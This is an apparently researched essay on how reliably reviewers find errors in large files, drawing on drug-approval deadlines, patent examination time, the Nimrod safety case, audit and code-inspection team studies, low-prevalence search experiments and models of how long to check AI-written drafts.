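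Elasky and colleagues studied when critiques help, using AI models to judge answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had read the critic's opinion. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may behave differently.

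### Where machine reading helps

Machine reading worked best where the target was narrow and people had many examples with known answers. A radiology department can find out how often its software misses cancer before relying on it, and a lawyer can decide in seconds whether an email is about shredding. People also made the final decision on everything the machine selected. Radiologists still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and people looked at every document that Waterloo's team handed over.

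The AI-assisted teams had none of these advantages when they looked for coding errors in 2024. The errors were of many kinds, and ChatGPT was much worse at finding them than the people it was assisting. Checking its output could also require a researcher to understand the code herself, which was the work the AI was supposed to save. The studies of Nature papers and mathematical proofs suggest that newer models are stronger, but checking their comments still takes work.

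The number of errors caught also depends on how reviewers use the software's output. Suppose software flags 71% of the serious errors in a set of reports, as the best system did in Litvak's test, and a reviewer recognises 80% of the errors it flags. If she checks only the flags, she catches 57% of all the serious errors, compared with 40% for the reviewer in the earlier examples who reads everything without help. If she reads the reports herself before checking the flags, she catches 74%, provided that her misses are unrelated to the software's. With a 30% chance of a decisive error and no false alarms, the chance that one remains after a review finds none is 20% for the reviewer alone, 16% if she checks only the flags and 10% if she does both.

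If the software flags only 30% of the errors, as the weakest system in that test did, a reviewer who checks only the flags would find 24% of them, fewer than if she had read the reports herself without the software.

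## Whether more time helps with large regulatory files

The four views disagree about how much extra time would help reviewers. More time per file should improve their decisions considerably if they miss errors because they have too much to cover, but only a little if expert attention runs out even on a short paper. Regulators are a good test case because they judge very large files under time limits, and some of their mistakes come to light later.

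### What a drug application contains

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, say the application includes the drug's intended use, its chemistry, how it acts on the body and how the body processes it, the results of all laboratory and human studies, and the manufacturing method. The application can exceed 100,000 pages. At 25 pages an hour, the rate in the earlier example, one person would need about two working years to read it once. The FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for "priority" drugs that promise a significant advance.

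The FDA therefore divides the file by subject. Physicians judge the clinical trials, statisticians reanalyse the data, and other specialists review the animal studies, dosing and manufacturing. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, the review starts with the disease and its existing treatments, then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, and then considers how to manage the risks that remain. The agency can also consult a committee of outside experts.

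Dividing the file among specialists makes the load manageable, but many pages probably get a close reading from only one of them. They could easily miss a problem that shows up only when someone compares two parts of the file. Reviewers also have to decide more than whether to approve a drug. Cohen and colleagues point out that a rushed review could let a useful drug through at an unsafe dose or without a warning about a dangerous interaction.

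### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency had to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997.

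In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials challenged the finding in the same journal that year. Carpenter published a fuller analysis with other colleagues in 2012.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first showed, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, that the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. There was no such peak for drugs submitted before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in their approvals moved with it.

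They then followed 337 drugs after approval, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% range |
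|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though their size is very uncertain. They don't show that more time would help, because drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had nearly all the time allowed, while many in the comparison group had less.

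Downing and colleagues (2017), whose abstract appears in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those that took longer. If more review time prevented safety events, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the most. Reviewers probably approve straightforward drugs quickly and argue about difficult ones until the deadline, so a drug's difficulty could explain both its late approval and its later safety events.

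Carpenter and colleagues suggest instead that the damage happens in the final weeks, when reviewers settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels at the end. Drugs were also less likely to go to an outside committee once reviews had deadlines. If the problem is the rush at the end, a longer deadline might only postpone it.

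Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used the FDA's internal records and found no link between the timing of a review and later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Two of them had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply. The 219 drugs they studied included only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, so the study could have missed a real effect.

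They also argue, more convincingly, that these safety problems were generally not discernible in the file, so reviewers might not have been able to prevent them. Suppose a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, and its trials included 3,000 people. There is a 74% chance that the side effect never occurred in the trials, in which case no amount of reading would reveal it. Later safety problems are therefore a poor measure of what reviewers missed.

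### Approvals before holidays

Cohen and colleagues looked at informal deadlines, such as the end of the year and holidays. In records from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. The researchers call this pattern "desk-clearing".

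Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs approved in other months for the same disease in the same year. The excess was larger in years when regulators made a larger share of their approvals in December. Anyone can report an adverse effect, and popular drugs attract more reports, but the excess remained in the American data after the researchers adjusted for how widely each drug was used.

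This is better evidence against haste than the deadline studies, because the approach of Thanksgiving doesn't make a drug harder to judge. December's drugs were also no more novel than others. Drugs that were due for a decision in December, judging by when the company applied, had no more adverse effects than the rest, which suggests that companies weren't timing their weakest applications to be decided during a busy period.

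That last result also counts slightly against the desk-clearing explanation. A drug due in December was presumably more likely to be approved then, so if haste caused the harm, some of the excess should have appeared in this group. The effect may have been too diluted to detect. The study covers bursts of approvals at particular times of year, so it can't show whether reviewers would do better with an extra month for every file.

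FDA approvals still peaked in December in 2025. Lanier (2026), in *US FDA caps 2025 with December high of 27 drug approvals*, counted 226 approvals that year, 12% of them in December.

### Patent examiners

The US Patent Office provides a better test because it cuts the time it gives examiners on a fixed schedule. Examiners must decide, among other things, whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone in the field, so they search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. The law presumes that an application qualifies, and an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant the patent. An examiner who runs out of time is therefore likely to grant too much.

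Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. The table gives the hours for one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest. The last column shows the percentage-point rise in the share of applications granted, adjusted for years of experience.

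| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers, using records of 1.4 million applications, and compared each examiner before and after a promotion. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading. Senior examiners have less time per application, but they also have more experience, and the people who stay long enough to become senior may have been more generous from the start.

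Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so an examiner shouldn't get better ones after a promotion. Examiners also wait different lengths of time for promotion, especially at the higher grades, so the effect of a promotion can be separated from that of another year in the job. Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted and did not keep climbing between promotions. At grade 14, they jumped and then fell by about two points over the next several years. Gradual learning or growing laziness wouldn't produce that pattern.

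At the last two promotions, examiners also gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague checking them. Those two steps account for more than half of the rise in the table but only about a fifth of the hours lost, so part of the effect may come from losing a second reader. Each lost hour may also do more damage when few are left. Grant rates rose at grades 12 and 13 too, where supervision stayed the same, so time probably matters by itself.

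Frakes and Wasserman estimate that halving the hours patent examiners get for an application raises the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The overall average is 68%. Examiners with less time searched less for prior art and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier documents.

The extra patents seem to be worse. Their owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less, though renewals and citations are better measures of a patent's value than of its validity. Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new research, describes more direct evidence from the pair's later work. Legal challenges in the United States and foreign patent offices' decisions on the same inventions suggest that the extra patents involved more mistakes. Applicants were no more likely to appeal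 against rejections by examiners who were short of time, so the mistakes were mostly patents that should have been refused.

The patent evidence is the strongest that reviewers need more time, but it seems to conflict with the BMJ trial, where reviewers spent less time on the third paper and found no fewer errors. The results may differ because of what reviewers can do with an extra hour. A patent examiner can search for another document outside the file, while a journal reviewer who has already read the paper may have no particular next step, and rereading it may not reveal what she missed. Even for patents, halving the hours changed the outcome of at most about one application in five.

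### What it would cost to double the time

Most patents never earn money or end up in court. Lemley, a law professor, argued in 2001 that it therefore makes sense to examine applications quickly and let the courts look closely at the few that matter. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replaced Lemley's rough guesses with their own estimates and concluded that examiners should spend more time on applications.

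According to an estimate described in Jotwell, doubling patent examination time would cost $660 million a year and lead to about 80,000 fewer patents. It would save more than $490 million in lawsuits and $110 million in challenges heard by the Patent Office. It would save another $300 million by shortening exchanges between examiners and applicants, because rushed examiners often send poor rejections that lead to more rounds of argument.

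Without that last item, the savings come to about $600 million, which is less than the cost. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) gives a higher figure for lawsuits, nearly $572 million, which would make the plan roughly break even on legal savings alone. Both estimates leave out the harm that invalid patents do by raising prices or blocking other inventors, and including it would strengthen the case for more time.

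Jotwell questions whether the office could hire enough good examiners and whether $660 million is realistic, given that it already spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents. The estimate also assumes that adding hours would have the opposite effect from removing them. IPWatchdog, a patent news site, disputes that "bad patents" are a serious problem.

*Irrational Ignorance* treats hours as the main constraint, but *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found examiners issuing cut-and-paste rejections and concluded that more time alone would not guarantee more thorough work. The 2022 paper recommends more careful examination from the start for patents that cover approved drugs, because the office can know in advance that they are important. Most applications would still get a quick examination, which would keep part of Lemley's argument.

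### A safety file that nobody read properly

Some reviewers approve a large file without reading it closely. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe enough to fly. Some AI companies now write similar documents about their models. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

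*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the work was accepted as complete. QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed the best chance to find design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. This assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. He recommended that future safety cases be much shorter and easier to understand.

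The Nimrod case shows that a file can pass through several organisations without anyone checking it properly, even when lives depend on it. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because inquiries of this kind take place only after a disaster. The case is also weak evidence that reviewers need more time. People who already believed the aircraft was safe might well have left the reports unread even with another six months. A shorter file would have made the open hazards harder to overlook, but it would not have made anyone doubt that the aircraft was safe.

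### AI in drug review

The FDA is now trying to save reviewers' time with AI. In June 2025 it gave staff a language-model tool called Elsa, which can summarise reports of adverse effects and compare drug labels, and in December it announced AI agents for multi-step tasks. Before Elsa's launch, the agency quoted a scientist who said AI had cut some work from three days to minutes. CNN reported in July 2025 that some employees said Elsa had made up studies.

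Saving three days would help if reviewers spent them on the parts of the file that need judgment. It would do little for safety if the agency set shorter deadlines instead. Checking for invented studies also takes time. The FDA's safety record over the next few years will be hard to interpret. RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* describes early retirements, buyouts and layoffs at the agency that year, while the number of novel drugs it approved fell only from 50 to 46. If more of those drugs turn out to have problems, the loss of staff will be as plausible a cause as the software.

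### How to test the value of time

A direct test would give extra time to some files at random. The Patent Office could do this easily, since it receives around 600,000 applications a year. It would need about 1,400 applications with extra time and 1,400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop in the grant rate from 68%. Examiners who didn't know which applications had received extra time could then re-examine a sample from each group to find both wrongful rejections and wrongful grants. Jotwell notes that the office has run several pilot programmes, but not in a way that makes them easy to evaluate. In 2010 the office added two hours to every application at once, which left no comparison group.

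The same test would be impractical for new drugs. About 5% of the drugs that Schick and colleagues studied were later withdrawn. Detecting a doubling of that rate would require around 860 approved drugs. The FDA takes more than ten years to approve that many, and it would then take years for problems to appear.

Regulators could instead plant errors in old applications and give them to several review teams. Some teams would get the full file with twice the original hours, and others would get half the file with the original hours. Both changes should raise the detection rate substantially if load is the cause, but neither should help much if attention is the limit. Some of the planted errors should require reviewers to look outside the file or compare distant parts of it, since the patent results suggest that extra time matters most for those.

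## Whether more reviewers help

Instead of giving one reviewer twice as long, an institution can give the same file to two people. If each reviewer finds a share p of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, all n of them will miss a given error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Together they find

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The BMJ's reviewers each found about 30% of errors. At that rate, three reviewers would together find 66%, and six would find 88%. If they raised no false alarms, six reviewers would lower the risk of a decisive error from 30% to 5%.

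False alarms add up in the same way. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 20% of sound reports, 49% of sound reports will get an objection from at least one of three reviewers. Someone then has to work out which objections are right.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding any given error in the easier half and a 5% chance in the harder half. Each reviewer still finds 30% of the errors on average, but adding reviewers helps much less.

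| Reviewers | Errors found, all equally difficult | Errors found, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

The reviewers in the last column never talk to each other, so they miss the same errors only because those errors are hard for all of them. If a report has a 30% chance of containing a decisive error and ten reviewers find none, the chance that it still contains one is about 1% by the simple formula and 11% in the mixed case.

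Reviewers who learned the same methods tend to recognize the same mistakes and miss the same ones. Relying on the same documents can be a bigger problem. If a company leaves a failed test out of the evidence file, a tenth reader of that file is no more likely to discover it than the first. The invented references at NeurIPS got past three to five reviewers per paper, probably because none of them searched for the titles. AI reviewers may miss the same problems more often than human reviewers do, since their criticisms overlap more.

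Reviewers may also read a file less carefully when they know a colleague will read it too. If this lowers each reviewer's detection rate from 30% to 16%, two reviewers together find no more than one careful reviewer would have found alone.

### Team size at a software company

Porter and colleagues tested inspection teams of different sizes on real work at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. A typical release of the company's switching software needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants, so smaller teams could have saved a lot of time.

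The experiment ran for 18 months on a project to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The researchers randomly assigned each new piece of code, about 300 lines on average, to teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn mostly from a pool of 11 developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams, and the code's author sometimes had to fix the defects the first team had found before the second team began. Reviewers read the code alone and then met to agree on a list of defects.

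Over 88 inspections, Porter and colleagues concluded that changing the size of a team or splitting it into two smaller ones did not significantly change how many defects reviewers found. Two reviewers found as many per 1,000 lines as four did. Single reviewers did worse, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after seven inspections.

Four reviewers did no better than two, which is puzzling because reviewers seldom found the same defects. In at least half of the inspections, no two people had noticed the same defect before the meeting. Individuals also found about as many defects in teams of four as in teams of two, so the larger teams should have brought roughly twice as many to their meetings.

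Some of those defects may have been lost in the meeting. Larger teams threw out a bigger share of the problems that their members had noted, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of these were real. Teams did have many problems to throw out, since only 13% of those that people noted while reading alone were defects that affected how the program worked. Chance could also explain the result. Only 13 inspections used a team of four, and at the typical rate a 300-line piece of code would yield three or four defects.

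Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, reanalysed the same data to find what explained the variation in the number of defects found. The length of the code, its function in the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers accounted for about half of the variation. Team size, the number of teams and repairs between their inspections accounted for about 2%.

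The effect of the code is partly to be expected, because longer code usually has more defects. The effect of the two influential reviewers is more informative, because the researchers assigned people at random. It suggests that who reads the code can matter more than how many people read it. It also casts some doubt on the poor results of single reviewers, because one of the two took part in none of the seven single-reviewer inspections. Once the researchers adjusted for the code and the people, team size made no significant difference (p = 0.6).

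Porter and colleagues concluded that companies would gain more from better ways of reading code than from rearranging teams. That fits the experiment in which junior reviewers with a list of specific questions caught far more switched outcomes than a journal's own reviewers did.

### Layers of review in an audit

Audit firms combine reviewers of different ranks. Junior staff carry out most of the tests and record them in working papers. A senior auditor reviews the papers, and then a manager does. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, report that managers spend more than half of their working hours reviewing.

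Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) report in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* that reviewers of working papers rarely find more than half of the seeded errors, even in highly simplified experiments. The best result they cite is 75%, for specialists looking for errors common in their own industry.

How much a second reviewer helps depends partly on how she differs from the first. Audit researchers distinguish mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum or a miscopied number, from conceptual errors, such as using the wrong test or misreading its result. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found that seniors caught more mechanical errors and managers caught more conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found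 the same pattern one level down, with junior staff better than seniors at finding mechanical errors and worse at finding conceptual ones. They also found that a junior paired with a senior did better than two seniors.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a senior finds 60% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, a manager does the reverse, and a file has equal numbers of each. Either reviewer alone would find 45% of all the errors. Two seniors would find 84% of the mechanical errors but only 51% of the conceptual ones, or about 68% overall. A senior and a manager would find 72% of both kinds.

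Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested the professional guidance of the time, which advised having each rank look only for the errors it is good at finding. Half of the 35 managers and 39 seniors in the study looked for one kind of error, and half reviewed everything. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate and took longer.

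This seems to conflict with the success of the junior journal reviewers, who also had a narrow task. The difference may be that the juniors had nine specific questions to answer, while an auditor asked to "look for conceptual errors" isn't told where to look or what to compare. The auditor still has to read the whole file, and must also decide which problems to ignore.

Working together can cancel some of the benefit of a second reviewer. Owhoso and colleagues compared real teams with "nominal" teams, made by pooling the findings of an audit senior and a manager who had worked separately. The nominal teams found more mechanical errors, but not more conceptual ones. Perhaps managers in the real teams assumed that the senior had checked the arithmetic. When auditors reviewed a company outside their own industry, they were poor at finding errors of either kind, and the real teams did worse than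 the nominal teams on both.

A reviewer also usually sees the first person's conclusion. Frank and Hoffman tested how much this matters in an experiment described in the American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought*. They asked 119 managers at two large audit firms to review a junior colleague's judgment about whether a competitor's cheaper product had made a company's unsold stock less valuable. The colleague had recommended either leaving the stock's recorded value unchanged or reducing it by $1.2 million. Some managers also learned that the colleague liked or disliked the company's controller, who runs its accounting.

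| Colleague's recommendation | Managers' average reduction, told nothing about feelings | Managers' average reduction, told about feelings |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | $119,200 | $42,000 (colleague liked the controller) |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 (colleague disliked the controller) |

Managers who knew nothing of the colleague's feelings were not significantly swayed by the recommendation. Those who knew of them had a reason to distrust it but followed it more closely, and the gap between their two averages was about five times as large. In a separate survey, 38 of 40 auditors said that feelings can distort a judgment. Frank and Hoffman suggest that trying to ignore a piece of information keeps it in mind. Whatever the cause, warning a second reviewer that the first may be biased doesn't make her independent. It would be safer for her to reach her own figure before seeing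 his.

A second reviewer must also be willing to report what she finds. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors in Germany how they would respond to finding an error after the formal review had ended. Auditors were less willing to report mechanical errors if their office blamed people for mistakes than if it treated mistakes as normal. They were also less willing to report a colleague's error than their own.

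### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

In the earlier example of capture-recapture, two reviewers found twelve and ten errors, with six in common, which implied that both had missed about four. Six errors were found only by the first reviewer and four only by the second. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by the number that both found gives the same estimate: 6 × 4 / 6 = 4.

The estimate is too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a document has ten easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, with a 20% chance. On average each reviewer finds ten, and they have 6.8 in common, mostly easy ones. The formula gives a total of 14.7. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed one or two errors when they had missed about seven.

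Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite mistake. Their lists overlap less, so the estimate is too high. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent and gave it up, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. Two reviewers who look for different things may therefore find the most errors but give a poor estimate of how many are left.

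Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the method on eight versions of documents that set out what a program should do. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had read each version, which contained 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed many smaller teams from these readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

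The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of errors found by exactly one of k reviewers, multiplies it by (k − 1)/k, and adds the result to the total found. If four reviewers find 16 errors, eight of which were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 16 + 8 × 3/4 = 22.

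Other tests of capture-recapture have had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of defects, and they improved it with a correction based on past experience. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used student project documents with natural errors and got estimates that were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that most studies had evaluated the method and that the field still needed experience of applying it.

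A simpler option is to ask reviewers what share of the errors they think they found. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) tested this with 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom who had just read some code with a checklist. The median error in their estimates was zero, so overestimates and underestimates balanced out, though any one engineer could still have been far off. Auditors seem to do worse. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers of working papers were overconfident in their judgments about errors, whatever their rank.

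When there are only two reviewers and they find few of the same errors, they have good reason to keep looking. Even if they find mostly the same errors, that is a poor reason to stop, because both may have found only the easy ones.

### A second reviewer or more time

None of these experiments compared adding a reviewer with doubling the first one's time, but it is possible to work out when each would be better. Suppose the first reviewer finds a share p of the errors, and would find p′ with twice the time. A second reviewer is the better choice if her chance of finding an error that the first one missed is greater than

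(p′ − p) / (1 − p).

If extra time would raise the first reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 50%, the second reviewer has to find a sixth of the errors the first one missed to match that gain. If it would raise the rate to 60%, she has to find a third.

The experiment by Baum and colleagues on small and large code changes allows a rough comparison between adding a second reviewer and giving one reviewer more time. Reviewers spent about an hour on three changes and found about 8 of the 22 errors. People who took longer found about one more error for every 15 minutes, so an extra hour might have brought the total to 12. A second reviewer of the same ability would have brought it to between 13 and 14 if the two missed errors independently, and to fewer if both tended to miss the same ones. The two options are close, but the people who took longer may also have been more careful, in which case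 an extra hour alone would add less.

When the first reviewer can't finish the file, giving her more time is clearly better than adding a second reviewer. Suppose she has time to read only half of it and catches 60% of the errors there, or 30% of the total. With twice the time, she would catch 60% of the total. If a second person read the same half instead, the two would catch only 42%. If the second person read the other half, they would also catch 60%, but neither could notice a contradiction between the halves.

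Once the first reviewer has read everything and has no particular next step, adding a second reviewer usually helps more than having the first one continue. In this example, a second reviewer would raise the detection rate from 60% to as much as 84%. To match that alone, the first reviewer would have to find 60% of the errors she missed the first time. A second reviewer helps most if she has different expertise, works without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions and submits her own list before they meet.

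## What happens when almost everything under review is sound

Adding reviewers helps only if each one keeps looking for errors, which is hard when there are almost none to find. In many examples so far, 30% of reports contained a serious error. In most large evidence files, the share is much lower. Someone who has checked 200 sound invoices expects the next one to be sound too. She may then pass a faulty one, and she will probably never find out.

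### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have mostly studied this problem with pictures. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images a little like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff reported a similar experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among blurred photographs of other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

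| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct themselves, prevalence no longer made a significant difference. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that in many of the misses, people had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. Each group had ten people, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected. People also answered in less than three seconds on average, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a document is unlikely to make this kind of mistake.

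*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the most realistic test, which took place in a hospital. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of all the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven weren't especially hard to see.

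The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so it differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. That probably doesn't explain the gap, because the nine radiologists in the earlier comparison did worse in the laboratory than in the clinic. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy.

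### Raising the threshold or giving up early

One explanation is that people want more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of the faults and wrongly flags 7% of the sound items when half of the items are faulty. If she keeps the same threshold for a file of 10,000 items with 100 faults, she will miss seven faults and raise 693 false alarms.

Signal detection theory, the usual model of such decisions, assumes that the reviewer's levels of suspicion for sound items and for faulty items form two overlapping bell curves. Under this model, she would make the fewest total mistakes by raising her threshold for flagging an item until she missed 53 faults and gave 12 false alarms. Her ability to tell sound items from faulty ones would not change. The higher threshold is sensible if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but not if one missed fault could overturn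 the report's conclusion.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The drop in willingness is probably smaller than the published results suggest, because smaller studies tended to report larger drops.

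The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of evidence files seldom get such feedback, so their thresholds may move less. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to count milder cases as targets. A reviewer who finds no serious errors might similarly start to report trivial ones.

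Another explanation is that people stop searching too soon. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, answers leading up to a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than those leading up to a correct detection. But haste does not seem to be the whole problem, because slowing people down does not solve it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that did not remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Both explanations could be partly right, since a person can search less and also demand more evidence before deciding that she has found something.

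A more recent suggestion is that people miss rare targets because they are bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and asked them after a quarter of the images whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. It can't be the whole explanation, because people answered "absent" more slowly when their minds wandered but faster when targets were rare.

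### How much checking is worthwhile

A reviewer might also cut back on purpose. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should spend checking a draft written by AI. Let q be the chance that the draft contains an error, κ the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time needed to fix it, and c the time it costs others if it gets through. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The checking time that costs the least overall is then

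V = κ ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R).

If the error rate q is below q₀, checking isn't worth the time at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, so q₀ is 0.85%. The table gives the formula's results for several error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts that still have an error afterwards |
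|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The detection rate falls sharply as errors become rare, even though this imaginary checker is never bored or careless, so a low detection rate isn't always a sign of bad reviewing. The rate also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If a missed error wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, the best checking time at a 1% error rate would be 24 minutes, and the checker would catch 99% of errors.

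The model also predicts that a reviewer who is unsure of the error rate does better to guess too high than too low. Someone who believes the rate is 3% when it is really 30% will check each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of her drafts will go out with an error instead of 0.85%. With those errors counted as lost time, she ends up about 34 minutes worse off per draft. Someone who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is ends up only seven minutes worse off.

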